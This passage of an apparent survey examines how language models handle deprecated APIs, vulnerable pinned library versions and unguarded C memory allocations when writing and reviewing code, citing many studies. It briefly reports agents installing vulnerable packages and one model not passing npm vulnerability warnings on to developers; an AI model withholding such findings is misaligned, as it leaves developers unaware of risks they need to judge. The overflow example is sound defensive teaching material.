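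No published test of this kind seems to cover the strongest models of late 2026. Those models have later training cutoffs, and when run as agents they can open the installed library or read its change log. They probably write fewer deprecated calls than the models above, but how many fewer is unknown.

### What a reviewing model can know

A reviewing model's chance of catching a deprecated call depends first on when the deprecation happened. Take a reviewer whose training data ends in December 2020 and a project that uses a current version of PyTorch:

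| Line under review | What the reviewer could have learned | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| `torch.gels(b, A)` | PyTorch deprecated it in 2019 | Recommending `torch.lstsq`, which is also out of date |
| `torch.lstsq(b, A)` | It is the recommended function | Approving the line |
| `torch.linalg.lstsq(A, b)` | Nothing | Flagging the function as invented |

In the first row, the reviewer can know about the problem but might not mention it. Models writing code chose the replacement over the deprecated function 82% to 91% of the time in current code, which gives some reason for hope. But they might not recognise the old function as deprecated in someone else's code, particularly in a file full of other old calls.

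No published study appears to have measured reviewing models' miss rate or false alarm rate for deprecated calls, as studies have for cryptographic misuse. A direct test would be simple. Researchers could give a model a mix of code that uses deprecated calls and code that uses their replacements, state the library version, and count the flags in each group. They could then compare the results for functions deprecated before and after the model's training cutoff.

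The closest evidence on whether reviewing models catch deprecated functions comes from tests of related tasks. In one set-up used by Ashik and colleagues, the model had to check its own program before finishing and confirm that the deprecated function was absent. Combined with an instruction to reason first, this raised the use of recommended replacements from 95% to 99%. But the prompt had already told the model which function was deprecated, so a text search could have done that part of the check.

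The same study gave GPT-5 mini the documentation and used it to judge whether programs had adopted a change. It agreed with human annotators on 91.4% of 1,000 programs. However, it judged that about 89% of programs across the four set-ups had adopted the change. If the sample was spread evenly across the set-ups, a judge that approved every program would have agreed with the annotators almost as often.

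*Hallucination Inspector* (Tileria, Pârțachi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether GPT-5 mini could catch a different fault, invented code. Two open models had rewritten 51 pieces of Android code to replace deprecated calls, and many of the rewrites contained something invented, such as a constant called `CONTENT_TYPE_STREAM`. GPT-5 mini saw the old code, the new code and the signatures of both functions. It missed 33% of the faulty rewrites by one model and 44% of those by the other, and between a third and a half of its flags were false alarms. A simple program that looked up every name in Android's official specification missed 27% and 10% respectively, and raised no false alarms.

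These results suggest that looking a name up is more reliable than relying on a model's memory, at least for a small model like GPT-5 mini. The lookup program as it stands would not catch deprecated calls, because deprecated functions still exist. *APILOT* (2024), a tool for steering models away from outdated functions, collects deprecated functions from the libraries, parses the model's code and compares the two. In a manual evaluation, its collection method missed no deprecated functions.

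If a function was deprecated after the reviewing model's training cutoff, as in the second row of the table, asking the model to think harder cannot supply that fact, and neither can a second model with the same cutoff. A model with a later cutoff might catch the deprecation, as might a reviewer that can read the documentation or see warnings. Java compilers can warn about functions that a library has marked as deprecated. Python libraries usually issue warnings only when the call runs, and Python hides many of them by default, so a reviewer that only reads the source code will not see them.

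Models can often update deprecated code correctly once somebody has identified the deprecated function and its replacement. *A Systematic Study of Deprecated Android API Usage Updates* (Mahmud, Che and Yang, 2026) reports 139 correct updates out of 156 when the prompt named both. Adding a pattern that developers commonly use for that type of change raised the total to 147.

One of those patterns shows why a reviewer should not flag every deprecated call. An Android app often has to run on old phones that lack the new function, so developers keep both:

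```java
if (Build.VERSION.SDK_INT >= 23) {
    hour = picker.getHour();
} else {
    hour = picker.getCurrentHour();
}
```

Android has deprecated `getCurrentHour()`, but here it runs only on versions that lack `getHour()`. Flagging it would be a false alarm, and removing it would break the app on those versions. In other cases the flag is correct but there is no simple fix. Mahmud and colleagues found that Android recommends no replacement for about 14% of the deprecated functions and fields they examined, so the developer may have to redesign the feature or keep the old call for now.

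## Library versions with known vulnerabilities

Developers can also keep an old call working by continuing to install the old version of the library. Python projects usually list their libraries in a file called `requirements.txt`, where each line can restrict the version:

```
cryptography            # normally the newest version
cryptography>=41.0.3    # 41.0.3 or later
cryptography==41.0.3    # only 41.0.3
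```

The last line *pins* the version, so every machine installs the same code but gets no later security fixes until somebody changes the pin. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) opens with this example. Version 41.0.3 installs without a warning but has seven known vulnerabilities (CVEs). A program could use the right cipher and mode, never repeat a nonce, and still depend on a vulnerable library.

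### The PinTrace study

Wang and colleagues built PinTrace, a set of 1,000 Python questions posted on Stack Overflow between 2020 and 2025. The questions cover 267 libraries, and the researchers limited the share of popular ones such as pandas. They gave the questions to ten models: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and seven open models. Each model answered every question twice, once with the version in a comment beside each import and once with a requirements file. The researchers then checked whether each version existed and looked it up in a February 2026 copy of OSV, a public vulnerability database.

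When the models wrote library versions in comments, between 36.70% and 55.70% of tasks included at least one version with a known CVE. With requirements files, the range was 21.80% to 44.30%. Depending on the model, 63% to 75% of the vulnerable versions in comments had a CVE rated high or critical.

Depending on the model, 72.27% to 91.37% of the distinct CVEs were public before its knowledge cutoff. The median library version the models used was 9 to 31 months older than the cutoff.

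Both ends of the 9-to-31-month range are doubtful because they rely on the models' self-reported cutoffs. Kimi-K2.5's 9-month lag is based on a reported cutoff of April 2024, but its output included 95 versions released after that date, so its true cutoff is probably later and its lag longer. Qwen3.5-397B's 31-month lag is based on a reported cutoff of January 2026. The two models' median versions were released within a month of each other, in mid-2023, so nearly all the difference in lag comes from the reported cutoffs. GPT-5.4, which has a published cutoff, had a lag of about 16 months.

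### What the vulnerability rates measure

Wang and colleagues describe the main percentages as shares of the tasks with specified versions, but their formula divides by all 1,000 tasks. When a model gave no version, they used the newest release as of February 2026, and some of those releases also had CVEs.

This rule distorts the results for requirements files. GPT-5.4 specified a version for only about 176 library uses in those files, yet the study counts 427 vulnerable versions, so at least 251 of those versions did not come from the model. The results for comments are more reliable for GPT-5.4, which specified a version for all but about 115 library uses. Even if all 115 were vulnerable, the model specified at least 712 of the 827 vulnerable versions.

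The choice of libraries also raises the rates, because every library in PinTrace has had at least one CVE. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (2025) found that, among packages with vulnerability reports, a median of 87.5% of versions were affected. A model picking versions at random might therefore do worse than these ten models did. People also often use vulnerable versions. The same study found at least one in 75.8% of the open-source language-model projects that listed their dependencies.

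Rates in real projects are much lower. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) examined pull requests (proposed changes to a project). Of the dependencies that coding agents added or updated, 2.46% had a vulnerability that was already public at the time, compared with 1.64% for people. A patched version already existed for 86.58% of the agents' vulnerable choices. The agents and people may have worked on different tasks, so the gap is weak evidence that agents choose worse. These rates are lower than PinTrace's because the study counts single dependencies rather than whole tasks, includes libraries that have never had a CVE, and ignores vulnerabilities discovered later.

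PinTrace's comment format forces a model to name a version it might otherwise have left out. This requirement is fairly realistic for agents, which usually specify a version when they add a dependency. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) found that agents added a new dependency in only 1.3% of pull requests, but specified a version in 75.0% of those cases.

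A listed vulnerability may also be harmless in a particular program. One of the CVEs in `cryptography` 41.0.3 lets a malformed PKCS#7 certificate file crash the program. A program that only encrypts its own backups never opens such a file, so an attacker could not use this flaw against it. Wang and colleagues did not test whether the generated code could reach the vulnerable functions.

### Ten models, the same versions

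The models agreed closely on which versions to use. Wang and colleagues counted how often each model gave each version of each library in its comments. Across all ten models, 75% of the versions given for `requests`, a library for fetching web pages, were 2.31.0, although the library has had more than 50 releases. For the web library `djangorestframework`, 73% were 3.14.0, and for the numerical library NumPy, 43% were 1.24.3.

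The models gave 1,289 different vulnerable library versions, but the ten most common made up 26% of all occurrences of vulnerable versions. At least nine of the ten models gave each of the top five, which included `requests` 2.31.0 and `djangorestframework` 3.14.0.

The most common combination, `django==6.0.1`, is probably an artefact of the rule that filled in the newest release. The study attributes it to all ten models, but Django 6.0.1 came out in January 2026, after GPT-5.4's cutoff, and the study also reports that GPT-5.4 named no version released after its cutoff. `flask==3.1.2`, also in the top five, may have the same origin. The agreement on `requests` and `djangorestframework` does not have this problem, because both versions were already old by 2026.

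Wang and colleagues attribute the models' agreement on old versions to the popularity of those versions in the training data. Many developers create their requirements file with `pip freeze`, a command that lists the exact version of every installed Python library. `requests` 2.31.0 was the newest release for about a year from May 2023, and `djangorestframework` 3.14.0 for about 18 months from September 2022. Files saved in those periods would contain these versions, and many stay unchanged for years. A version released shortly before a model's training cutoff has had little time to appear in public code. Models from different companies are trained on much of the same code, so they would all assign the highest probability to the same old version.

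Models may also have learned to use `requests` 2.31.0 from security advice that was good at the time but went out of date, like the old recommendations for password hashing. That version fixed a vulnerability in earlier ones, so security notices in 2023 recommended it. Researchers later found other vulnerabilities in it.

This explanation fits the results well, but nobody has tested it directly. Wang and colleagues did not count how often each version appears in training data. Some models also learn from text that other models wrote, which could spread the same version choices between companies.

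### Asking another company's model

Using another company's model to write the code would probably do little to avoid these versions. It is less clear whether another company's model would catch them in review. No published study appears to have had models review library versions that other models chose, so any answer is an inference.

If reviewing models judge a version by how familiar it looks, `requests==2.31.0` would look normal to nearly all of them. Their approval would be weak evidence that the version is safe, because the writing and reviewing models may have learned it from the same files. But a model can write a flaw and still recognise it when asked, as the agents often did with their own C and C++ code, so reviewing models won't necessarily miss the versions that writing models agree on.

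Bagmar and Saraf (2026) ran the nearest test in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*. They asked coding agents to set up projects whose requirements files pinned vulnerable versions of ten popular libraries, including `cryptography==41.0.3`. They tested nine combinations of agent software and model, using models from Anthropic and OpenAI and the automatic model choice in the code editor Cursor. The agents installed the vulnerable version in all 270 runs. Only Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned the vulnerability, and only after installing the library, in 28 of 30 runs with one agent program and 15 of 30 with another.

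Nobody had asked these agents for a review. When Bagmar and Saraf told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to check every pinned version against known CVEs, it refused to install a vulnerable version of the library `urllib3` in 10 of 10 runs, compared with 2 of 10 without the instruction. This suggests a direct request can help a great deal. However, the comparison covers only one pinned version and did not measure how often the instruction makes the model reject a safe one.

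A reviewing model with outdated information can also raise false alarms. In *Large Language Models Versus Static Code Analysis Tools*, Gnieciak and Szandala (2025) had three models review ten small C# projects for problems that included outdated libraries. Mistral Large flagged version 9.0.5 of a database library as outdated, although it was the newest version available. The model's training data probably covered only earlier releases.

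### Safety instructions and supplied versions

To improve the models' choices, Wang and colleagues also first told them to avoid versions with known CVEs. In a separate test, they used OSV to help choose a specific version of each library and put it in the prompt. This was the newest release without a CVE or, for the 9% of libraries with no such release, usually the one with the fewest CVEs. The table shows the share of tasks with at least one vulnerable version.

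| Model | Original prompt | Told to avoid CVEs | Given versions to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46.2% | 44.0% | 10.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.5% | 54.8% | 15.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.7% | 51.9% | 15.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54.0% | 54.6% | 25.0% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 55.7% | 54.9% | 22.3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 50.4% | 49.4% | 15.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 51.7% | 50.8% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | 36.7% | 36.8% | 23.0% |
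| MiniMax-M2.5 | 52.1% | 50.2% | 19.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 51.7% | 49.9% | 27.6% |

The instruction made almost no difference, and Claude did somewhat worse with it. Each model answered each question only once per prompt, so some of the small changes may be due to chance. Supplying versions helped every model, partly because the researchers used the same database to choose the versions and to grade the answers. The test still shows that models mostly use the versions they receive. The remaining vulnerable versions came partly from libraries with no release free of known vulnerabilities and partly from libraries that the models added themselves.

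The supplied versions also made more of Gemini's and Claude's programs work. On a separate set of tasks with tests, the share of programs that passed rose from 18% to 52% for Gemini and from 7% to 46% for Claude. Many of the versions the models had chosen were too old to install on Python 3.12. GPT-5.4 rarely had this problem, and its pass rate fell slightly, from 49% to 47%.

Replacing a vulnerable version can require larger changes to a project. Wang and colleagues report that 95% of the vulnerable combinations had no CVE-free release with the same major version (the first number). Singla and colleagues report that about 58% of the agents' vulnerable choices had a patched release with the same major version, but they counted any release that fixed the known vulnerability, even if it had other CVEs.

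### Why looking a version up works better

A vulnerability database stores the affected versions as ranges. The entry for the PKCS#7 flaw covers `cryptography` from version 3.1 up to, but not including, 41.0.6. A program only has to compare numbers:

3.1 ≤ 41.0.3 < 41.0.6

The program reports the library version because it falls within the vulnerable range. The same comparison works for a rarely used version and for a vulnerability published this morning.

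A model working from memory has a harder task, because it has to recall the warning and compare version numbers as it writes the version. The requirements files it learned from contain `cryptography==41.0.3`, while the warning may mention only versions before 41.0.6. Models can fail at the comparison even when given the range. *PentestEval* (2025), a benchmark for security testing, found that models sometimes placed version 5.0.20 outside the range 5.0.0 to 5.0.23 when the range was written in mathematical symbols. They did better when it was written in words, and the weaker models made the mistake most often. Models also cannot recall vulnerabilities that researchers found after their training cutoff.

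Even when a tool looks up known vulnerabilities, the agent may not tell the developer what it found. In another experiment, Bagmar and Saraf had agents install 20 vulnerable JavaScript packages with npm, which prints a warning when a package has a known vulnerability. Claude Opus 4.8 passed the warning on in all 20 cases, but GPT-5.5 did so in only one. A check that blocks the installation does not rely on the model to pass on a warning. Bagmar and Saraf built one that looks up each pinned version in OSV before the installer runs, and it caught the one vulnerable pin they tested.

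The newest measurement, *YUL* (Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus, 2026), covers agents that can look up versions themselves. It uses 60 tasks across six dependency management systems and counts a version as stale if it rules out the newest release, which is a broader test than having a known vulnerability. Claude Opus 5.5 chose a stale version in 29% of runs and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 39%.

Neither agent did so in any of the 44 Python runs, mostly because they added libraries with a command that finds the newest version. Both did so in every run for GitHub Actions, a service that automates project tasks and has no such command. Without those runs, the rates fall to about 10% and 22%. PinTrace's Python results may therefore be weak evidence of what a current agent does when starting a new Python project, but they still apply where a model writes the version from memory.

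Sharma and colleagues then added a check that blocked stale versions and gave the agent the version to use. In runs where the agent had first chosen a stale version, Opus ended on the newest release in 39 of 42 and DeepSeek in 52 of 54. DeepSeek sometimes treated the correction as a possible attack because the suggested release was newer than any in its training data. In one run it rejected version 7 of a component as nonexistent.

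The newest release is not always suitable or safe. Both agents sometimes picked an older version on purpose, for example to support an old version of Java. The newest Django release in PinTrace's February 2026 data, 6.0.1, already had a known vulnerability.

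## Models reviewing their own code: the memory allocation case

A reviewing model's training doesn't cover vulnerabilities published later, but a reviewer can find other flaws from the code and some arithmetic. One such flaw occurs in C when a program reserves memory for a list whose length comes from outside the program. Blain and Noiseux included this flaw in a test of whether models detect mistakes in their own code.

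### How the allocation overflows

This function reads a list of numbers from a file. The file also states how many numbers it contains, and the program passes that count to the function as `n`:

```c
int *read_numbers(FILE *f, uint32_t n) {
    int *a = malloc(n * sizeof(int));
    if (a == NULL) return NULL;
    for (uint32_t i = 0; i < n; i++)
        if (fscanf(f, "%d", &a[i]) != 1) break;
    return a;
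}
```

Each integer takes four bytes. With 32-bit memory sizes and n = 2³⁰ + 1, the product 2³² + 4 wraps round to 4, so `malloc` reserves room for only one integer. The reservation succeeds, so the check for `NULL` doesn't catch the error. The second number in the file is then written outside the reserved memory. The loop stops when the file ends, so an attacker can choose how far to write. A file with 20 numbers would overwrite 76 bytes of neighbouring memory. Depending on what is stored there, the attacker may be able to crash the program or take control of it.

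One line before the allocation prevents this:

```c
if (n > SIZE_MAX / sizeof(int)) return NULL;
```

`SIZE_MAX` is the largest memory size the machine can represent. The guard divides instead of multiplying, so the check itself can't overflow. With 32-bit sizes, it rejects any n above 2³⁰ − 1. A programmer can also call `calloc(n, sizeof(int))`, which takes the two numbers separately and, in modern C libraries, checks whether multiplying them would overflow.

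Most servers, desktop computers and phones now use 64-bit memory sizes, and on those machines the original function is safe from this overflow. `sizeof(int)` is a 64-bit value there, so C converts `n` to 64 bits before multiplying. The program asks for about 4.3 GB and either gets it or fails. Similar code can still overflow:

| Code | Input | Reserved with 32-bit sizes | Reserved with 64-bit sizes |
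|---|---|---|---|
| `malloc(n * sizeof(int))`, 32-bit `n` | 2³⁰ + 1 | 4 bytes | 4.3 GB, or the call fails |
| `malloc(n * sizeof(int))`, 64-bit `n` | 2⁶² + 1 | 4 bytes | 4 bytes |
| `malloc(w * h * sizeof(int))`, 32-bit `w` and `h` | 65,537 and 65,536 | 262,144 bytes | 262,144 bytes |

The last row could come from a program that handles an image of about 17 GB. C multiplies from left to right, so it computes `w * h` in 32 bits and converts the result to 64 bits only after it has overflowed. Writing `sizeof(int) * w * h` would give the right size on a 64-bit machine. To judge the line correctly, a reviewer therefore has to know the types of the variables and sometimes the machine.

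### What the solver found

For *Broken by Default* (April 2026), Blain and Noiseux wrote 500 prompts for security-critical code, 100 for each of five types of weakness. They gave the prompts to seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and collected 3,500 programs. Their company's tool, COBALT, then translated parts of each program into formulas for the solver Z3.

Z3 can find a value of n for which the allocation's 32-bit product wraps around, and anyone can check that value with a calculator. If the formula also includes the guard, which limits n to at most 2³⁰ − 1, Z3 can prove that no such value exists.

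COBALT flagged 55.8% of the 3,500 programs, or about 1,950. The rate ranged from 48.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 62.4% for GPT-4o, and was 87% for prompts about integer arithmetic. The study reports only 1,055 findings for which Z3 produced a failing input, so at least 45% of the flagged programs have no such proof.

The proofs also assume 32-bit arithmetic. This is correct for calculations like `w * h` above, but it makes a plain `malloc(n * sizeof(int))` look vulnerable on 64-bit machines, where it may not be. Blain and Noiseux ran seven representative examples with AddressSanitizer, which stops a program when it accesses memory it shouldn't, and six crashed. Seven chosen examples can't show how many of the other findings would still be valid on a 64-bit machine.

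*Can You Really Trust Code Copilots?* (Mou, Deng and colleagues, 2025) provides other evidence that models handle integer overflow badly. It introduced CoV-Eval, a benchmark that includes 18 code-completion tasks for each of 18 weaknesses. On integer overflow, none of the 20 models tested wrote secure code for more than nine of the 18 tasks, and GPT-4o did so for five.

A solver can also rank programs differently from a test that runs them. *The Illusion of Safety* (Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues, 2026) compared 8,918 C++ programs written by three open models and by people. The models' programs were about twice as likely to have a memory error or similar violation when run. But among the programs that a solver-based checker could decide, it flagged those written by people more often.

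### Security instructions and static tools

Blain and Noiseux added explicit security instructions in a smaller test with 50 prompts and five models. The share of flagged programs fell from 64.8% to 60.8% (162 to 152 of 250). Llama's rate rose by two points, or one program.

A general instruction helped newer agents much more. When Sun and colleagues told GPT-5.6 Sol to follow security best practices, the share of its C and C++ programs that were secure rose from 42% to 68% where similar code in the project was insecure, and from 91% to 100% where similar code was secure. These agents had different tasks and could also compile and run their code, so the better models may explain only part of the larger improvement.

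Blain and Noiseux also ran six static analysis tools on the 250 programs: Semgrep, Bandit, Cppcheck, Clang's analyzer, FlawFinder and CodeQL. Together the tools flagged 19 programs but missed 88 of the 90 flaws that Z3 had proved (97.8%).

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the tools. Of the 90 proven cases, 22 were in Python, which three of the six tools can't analyze. Python's ordinary integers also grow as needed instead of wrapping around, so the proofs for those 22 cases must concern some other flaw.

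Clang's history suggests that conventional static analysis can detect this kind of overflow, although the study concludes that it is structurally undetectable. Clang's analyzer used to have an experimental checker for overflowing multiplications in calls to `malloc`. According to the release notes in LLVM's *[analyzer] Delete `alpha.security.MallocOverflow`* (2024), the developers removed it because it was badly implemented and raised too many false alarms. In the discussion of the change, the developer vabridgers reported that programmers were switching the checker off.

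LLVM, the project that maintains Clang, had already added an optional checker that warns when an attacker can control the size of an allocation and the analyzer can't verify that the size stays within reasonable bounds. In the release notes, LLVM recommends it over the older checker, which could find the pattern but also flagged a lot of harmless code. The tools' high miss rate therefore results partly from keeping false alarms down.

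### The self-review test

Blain and Noiseux then had each of the five models in the smaller test review only those of its own programs that Z3 had proved flawed. The models identified the flaw in 70 of 89 programs (78.7%). GPT-4o scored lowest, with 12 of 18, and Mistral Large scored highest, with 17 of 17.

If those flags were genuine, the models could recognise most of these flaws but had still written them. As with SQL injection, they could have learned to write the flaw and to recognise it from different training data. Public C code is full of unguarded allocations, many of them harmless because the count is always small, while people point out the missing guard in security advisories and bug discussions.

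The evidence for a gap between writing and reviewing is the 70 programs in which the same model first wrote a flaw and then identified it. Blain and Noiseux emphasise the contrast between the 78.7% and the 55.8% of programs that COBALT flagged, but these figures are not directly comparable because the first is a share of flawed programs, the second is a share of all programs, and they come from different sets of prompts.

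That evidence is weaker than it looks, because every program in the test was flawed. A model that objected to everything would have matched Mistral Large's score of 100%. This could have happened, since GPT-4o-mini flagged every sound program when Masood and Vargas Martin tested it on cryptographic code. The memory allocation paper also doesn't specify what counted as identifying a flaw. Naming the overflow would be much better evidence that a model can review code than complaining about a missing comment or warning vaguely about memory.

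The 78.7% average is based on only 89 programs, so chance alone could put the true rate anywhere from roughly 69% to 86%. The scores for individual models are much less certain. Blain and Noiseux also have a commercial interest in concluding that developers need formal verification, although the 78.7%, if correct, supports the cheaper option of asking the model to check its work.

Researchers could test this better by adding only the missing guard to a copy of each flawed program and giving the model both versions in random order. A model that detects the missing guard should flag the flawed version and pass the other, while one that responds only to the presence of `malloc` would flag both.

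### CoV-Eval and its 92% recall

CoV-Eval comes closer to such a test because the models reviewed both flawed and sound programs of their own. Each model completed 324 pieces of code and then reviewed all of them. A judge model, VC-Judge, determined which were flawed. Mou and colleagues report a vulnerability recall of about 92% for two small models, Llama 3 8B and InternLM2 7B, and describe these models' ability to detect flaws in their own code as excellent.

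The figures appear to be mislabeled. VC-Judge found 85 of Llama 3 8B's programs flawed and 239 sound. No whole number out of 85 gives the reported 92.05%, but 220 out of 239 does, so the percentage seems to be the share of sound programs that the model correctly passed. The reported accuracy of 73.46% means that 238 of the model's 324 verdicts were right. If 220 of those were for sound programs, the model caught only 18 of the 85 flawed ones.

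The same calculation gives whole numbers for every model in this table:

| Model | Flaws caught | Miss rate | Sound programs flagged | False alarm rate | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 18 of 85 | 79% | 19 of 239 | 8% | 49% |
| InternLM2 7B | 25 of 89 | 72% | 18 of 235 | 8% | 58% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 51 of 84 | 39% | 55 of 240 | 23% | 48% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 66 of 81 | 19% | 65 of 243 | 27% | 50% |
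| GPT-4o | 68 of 88 | 23% | 87 of 236 | 37% | 44% |
| ChatGLM3 6B | 78 of 83 | 6% | 229 of 241 | 95% | 25% |

On this reading, the two small models reported to have excellent recall missed most of their flaws, while ChatGLM3, with a reported recall of only 5%, flagged nearly everything. Even if the paper's label is correct, only about half of Llama 3 8B's flags were right (78 of 157).

GPT-4o caught 77% of the flaws in its own code here, not far from the 67% in Blain and Noiseux's test. But it also flagged more than a third of its sound programs, an error their test could not detect. The larger models still did much better than chance, flagging flawed programs two to three times as often as sound ones.

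Some of the false alarms may have been correct. VC-Judge checked each program for one expected weakness, while the models could flag any weakness. Mou and colleagues examined a sample by hand and found an unanticipated weakness in about 8% of the programs. VC-Judge also agreed with human experts on only 74% to 78% of programs, and it is a fine-tuned version of Llama 3 8B, one of the models under test.

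A second test in the same paper shows why high recall alone is weak evidence that a model reviews code well. The models reviewed 531 of the Copilot programs from 2021, of which 477 were flawed. A reviewer that flagged every program would get an F-score of 94.64%, and no model did better. Judging by its reported scores, GPT-4o flagged 475 of the flawed programs but also 52 of the 54 sound ones. Mou and colleagues nevertheless conclude that most models identify vulnerable code well.

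A model that finds a flaw may still fail to repair it. GPT-4o repaired 43 of its 88 flawed programs in CoV-Eval, and Claude 3 Sonnet repaired 33 of 84.

### Self-review by 2026 models

The models in both studies are now old. Sun and colleagues ran the closest recent test. After agents wrote vulnerable C and C++ code, the researchers asked them in the same conversation, "Review the implementation you just wrote. Does it contain any bugs?" The agents named the specific memory error in about 70% of cases, with scores ranging from 64.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 75.8% for GPT-6 Astra.

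These scores are no higher than the 78.7% for much older models, but self-review may still have improved, because the newer test used real projects, applied a strict criterion and didn't mention security. It covered at most 60 programs per agent. The gap between writing and reviewing persists in current models, but their false alarm rate on their own code is still unknown because neither test included sound code.

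In a separate copy of each conversation, the researchers asked the agent why it had written the code that way. In about three-quarters of the answers, the explanation was that the agent had followed another part of the project, which contained a similar flaw. A model's account of its own behaviour is not always reliable, but the main experiment supports this one, because changing only that other code had a large effect on how often the agents wrote the flaw.

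Many recent models also check their code before anyone sees it. *SecReason* (Han, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studied six open models from 2026 that reason at length before they answer. The models usually drafted their program early, then kept reasoning for hundreds or thousands of tokens. Even so, 13% to 36% of their working programs failed the security tests on one benchmark, and 43% to 61% failed on another.

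In one example, Qwen3.6 had to build a web address from a user-supplied prefix and a trusted domain. Early in its reasoning, it wrote that the prefix must not contain `#` or `?`, but its draft checked only for slashes and empty text. The model then reread the draft, judged the check sufficient despite its earlier note, and delivered the code unchanged. With the prefix `evil.com#`, the address becomes something like `https://evil.com#.example.com`. The `#` ends the site's name, so the program contacts `evil.com` instead of the trusted domain.

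Han and colleagues then ran a static checker on the draft while the model was still reasoning and inserted a short warning when a rule matched. They tested this with two models on tasks where the models had previously introduced vulnerabilities. The share of attempts that produced working, secure code rose from below 15% to between 73% and 98%, depending on the model and benchmark. The models could usually fix a flaw after a warning, but the checker only detects flaws it has a rule for.

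A reviewing agent can also use such tools itself. In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026), an agent audits its own program with compiler warnings, static analyzers and tools that detect memory errors at run time. The researchers don't let it use fuzzing, which runs a program on many unusual inputs. They reserve fuzzing for measuring security afterwards, so the agent can't prepare its program for that test.

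Livshits (2026), in *LLMs + Security = Trouble*, argues that no amount of checking by models can guarantee secure code, because the most valuable flaws tend to lie on paths that a program rarely takes. A review that finds no flaws is therefore weak evidence that a program is safe. Human review and ordinary testing have the same limit, so this is no reason to skip a model's review. Livshits would instead restrict what the model can write. For the allocation flaw, a project could forbid multiplication inside `malloc`, require `calloc` or a similar checked function, and enforce this automatically, whether or not the model recognises the danger.

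## What reviewing models catch in ordinary use

Developers who show code to a model usually want something other than a security review. They may paste in a script and ask why it prints an extra character, or set an automatic reviewer to comment on every proposed change. A security team may instead have a model search the same code repeatedly for vulnerabilities and run the program to check each suspected one. Across these uses, some models fail to mention obvious flaws, while others find flaws that people had overlooked for decades.

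### Questions about something else

Sajadi, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Consider Security?*, sent GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 questions from Stack Overflow that contained insecure code but didn't mention security. One person had written a Python script that fetches a list of web addresses from a file, and wanted to know why `%0A` appeared after every address in the output. The script fetched each page like this:

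```python
requests.get(a, timeout=(2, 5), verify=False)
```

All three models explained how to remove the `%0A`, which is the line break at the end of each line in the file. None mentioned `verify=False`, which turns off certificate checking and lets an attacker impersonate the website.

The researchers used CodeQL to find Python and JavaScript questions with insecure code, and chose 300. For 150 of them, a forum user had pointed out the security problem in an answer or comment, and the researchers left these questions unchanged. Nobody had mentioned security in the replies to the other 150, and the researchers rewrote the code in these so that the models would be less likely to recognise it, using a tool that renames variables, restructures loops and adds lines that do nothing. They then read all 900 of the models' answers and counted the ones that warned about the flaw.

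| Model | Original questions, flaw mentioned on the forum | Rewritten questions, flaw not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 60 of 150 (40%) | 25 of 150 (17%) |
| Llama 3 | 42 of 150 (28%) | 19 of 150 (13%) |
| Claude 3 | 33 of 150 (22%) | 18 of 150 (12%) |

The abstract gives the range as 12.6% to 40%, but the lowest rate is Claude's 12%. Between them, the three models warned about only 71 of the original questions and 34 of the rewritten ones.

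Sajadi and colleagues suggest that the models did better on the original questions because they had seen them in training, along with the warnings. That may be right, but the two sets also differ in other ways. Forum users are more likely to comment on a conspicuous flaw, so the flaws in the original questions were probably easier to spot. Code full of names like `VAR_0` is also harder to follow. Testing the models on a rewritten version of the original 150 questions would have separated these explanations.

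The gap also depends on the flaw. The models warned about hard-coded cryptographic keys in 18 of 60 answers to the original questions and 6 of 21 answers to the rewritten ones, about 30% of each. They warned about sensitive information written to log files in 32 of 87 answers to the original questions, but in only 1 of 18 answers to the rewritten ones. These comparisons are rough because the rewritten questions included only six or seven examples of each flaw.

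A missing warning isn't always a serious failure, because some of the code may have been a throwaway test. The study included only flawed code, so it can't show how often the models warn needlessly. When the models warned about a flaw in the original questions, they explained its cause at least 91% of the time, compared with 82% for forum users.

The researchers then sent 50 questions on which no model had given a warning, 25 from each set, to GPT-4 again with a small addition.

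| Addition to the question | Original questions with a warning | Rewritten questions with a warning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 25 | 0 of 25 |
| "Address security vulnerabilities" | 19 of 25 | 6 of 25 |
| CodeQL's description of the flaw | 24 of 25 | 20 of 25 |

The first addition didn't say what was wrong, so GPT-4 must have been able to recognise most of the flaws in the original questions but either hadn't checked for them or hadn't mentioned them. On the rewritten questions the request usually wasn't enough, so GPT-4 probably failed to detect those flaws. The researchers tried several phrases and reported the best one, so another developer's wording might work less well.

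GPT-4 had CodeQL's description of the security problem but still failed to address the problem in six cases. In four others, it addressed the problem but did not answer the user's question.

These models date from 2024, but the agents that Sun and colleagues tested in 2026 also seldom warned about flaws unprompted, even though they could often name those flaws when asked.

### Automatic review of pull requests

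A general code review falls between these two requests, because the reviewer is asked to look for problems but not to concentrate on security. Amro and Alalfi (2025), in *GitHub's Copilot Code Review*, tested a February 2025 preview of GitHub's automatic reviewer. They submitted seven samples of deliberately vulnerable code as pull requests and let Copilot comment without further instructions.

| Sample | Files reviewed | Comments on first review | Subject of the comments |
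|---|---|---|---|
| Allsafe, an Android app | 117 of 123 | 4 | Ordinary bugs |
| WebGoat, a site for teaching security | 1,011 of 1,019 | 1 | Spelling |
| Cross-site scripting example | 6 of 9 | 0 | |
| SQL injection example | 4 of 9 | 2 | Spelling |
| Insecure cookie example | 7 of 11 | 2 | Spelling |
| Wireshark, a network analyser in C | 878 of 898 | 0 | |
| dvws-node, a web service | 46 of 50 | 0 | |

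None of the nine comments identified a vulnerability. Copilot missed even SQL injection, one of the best-documented flaws in programming.

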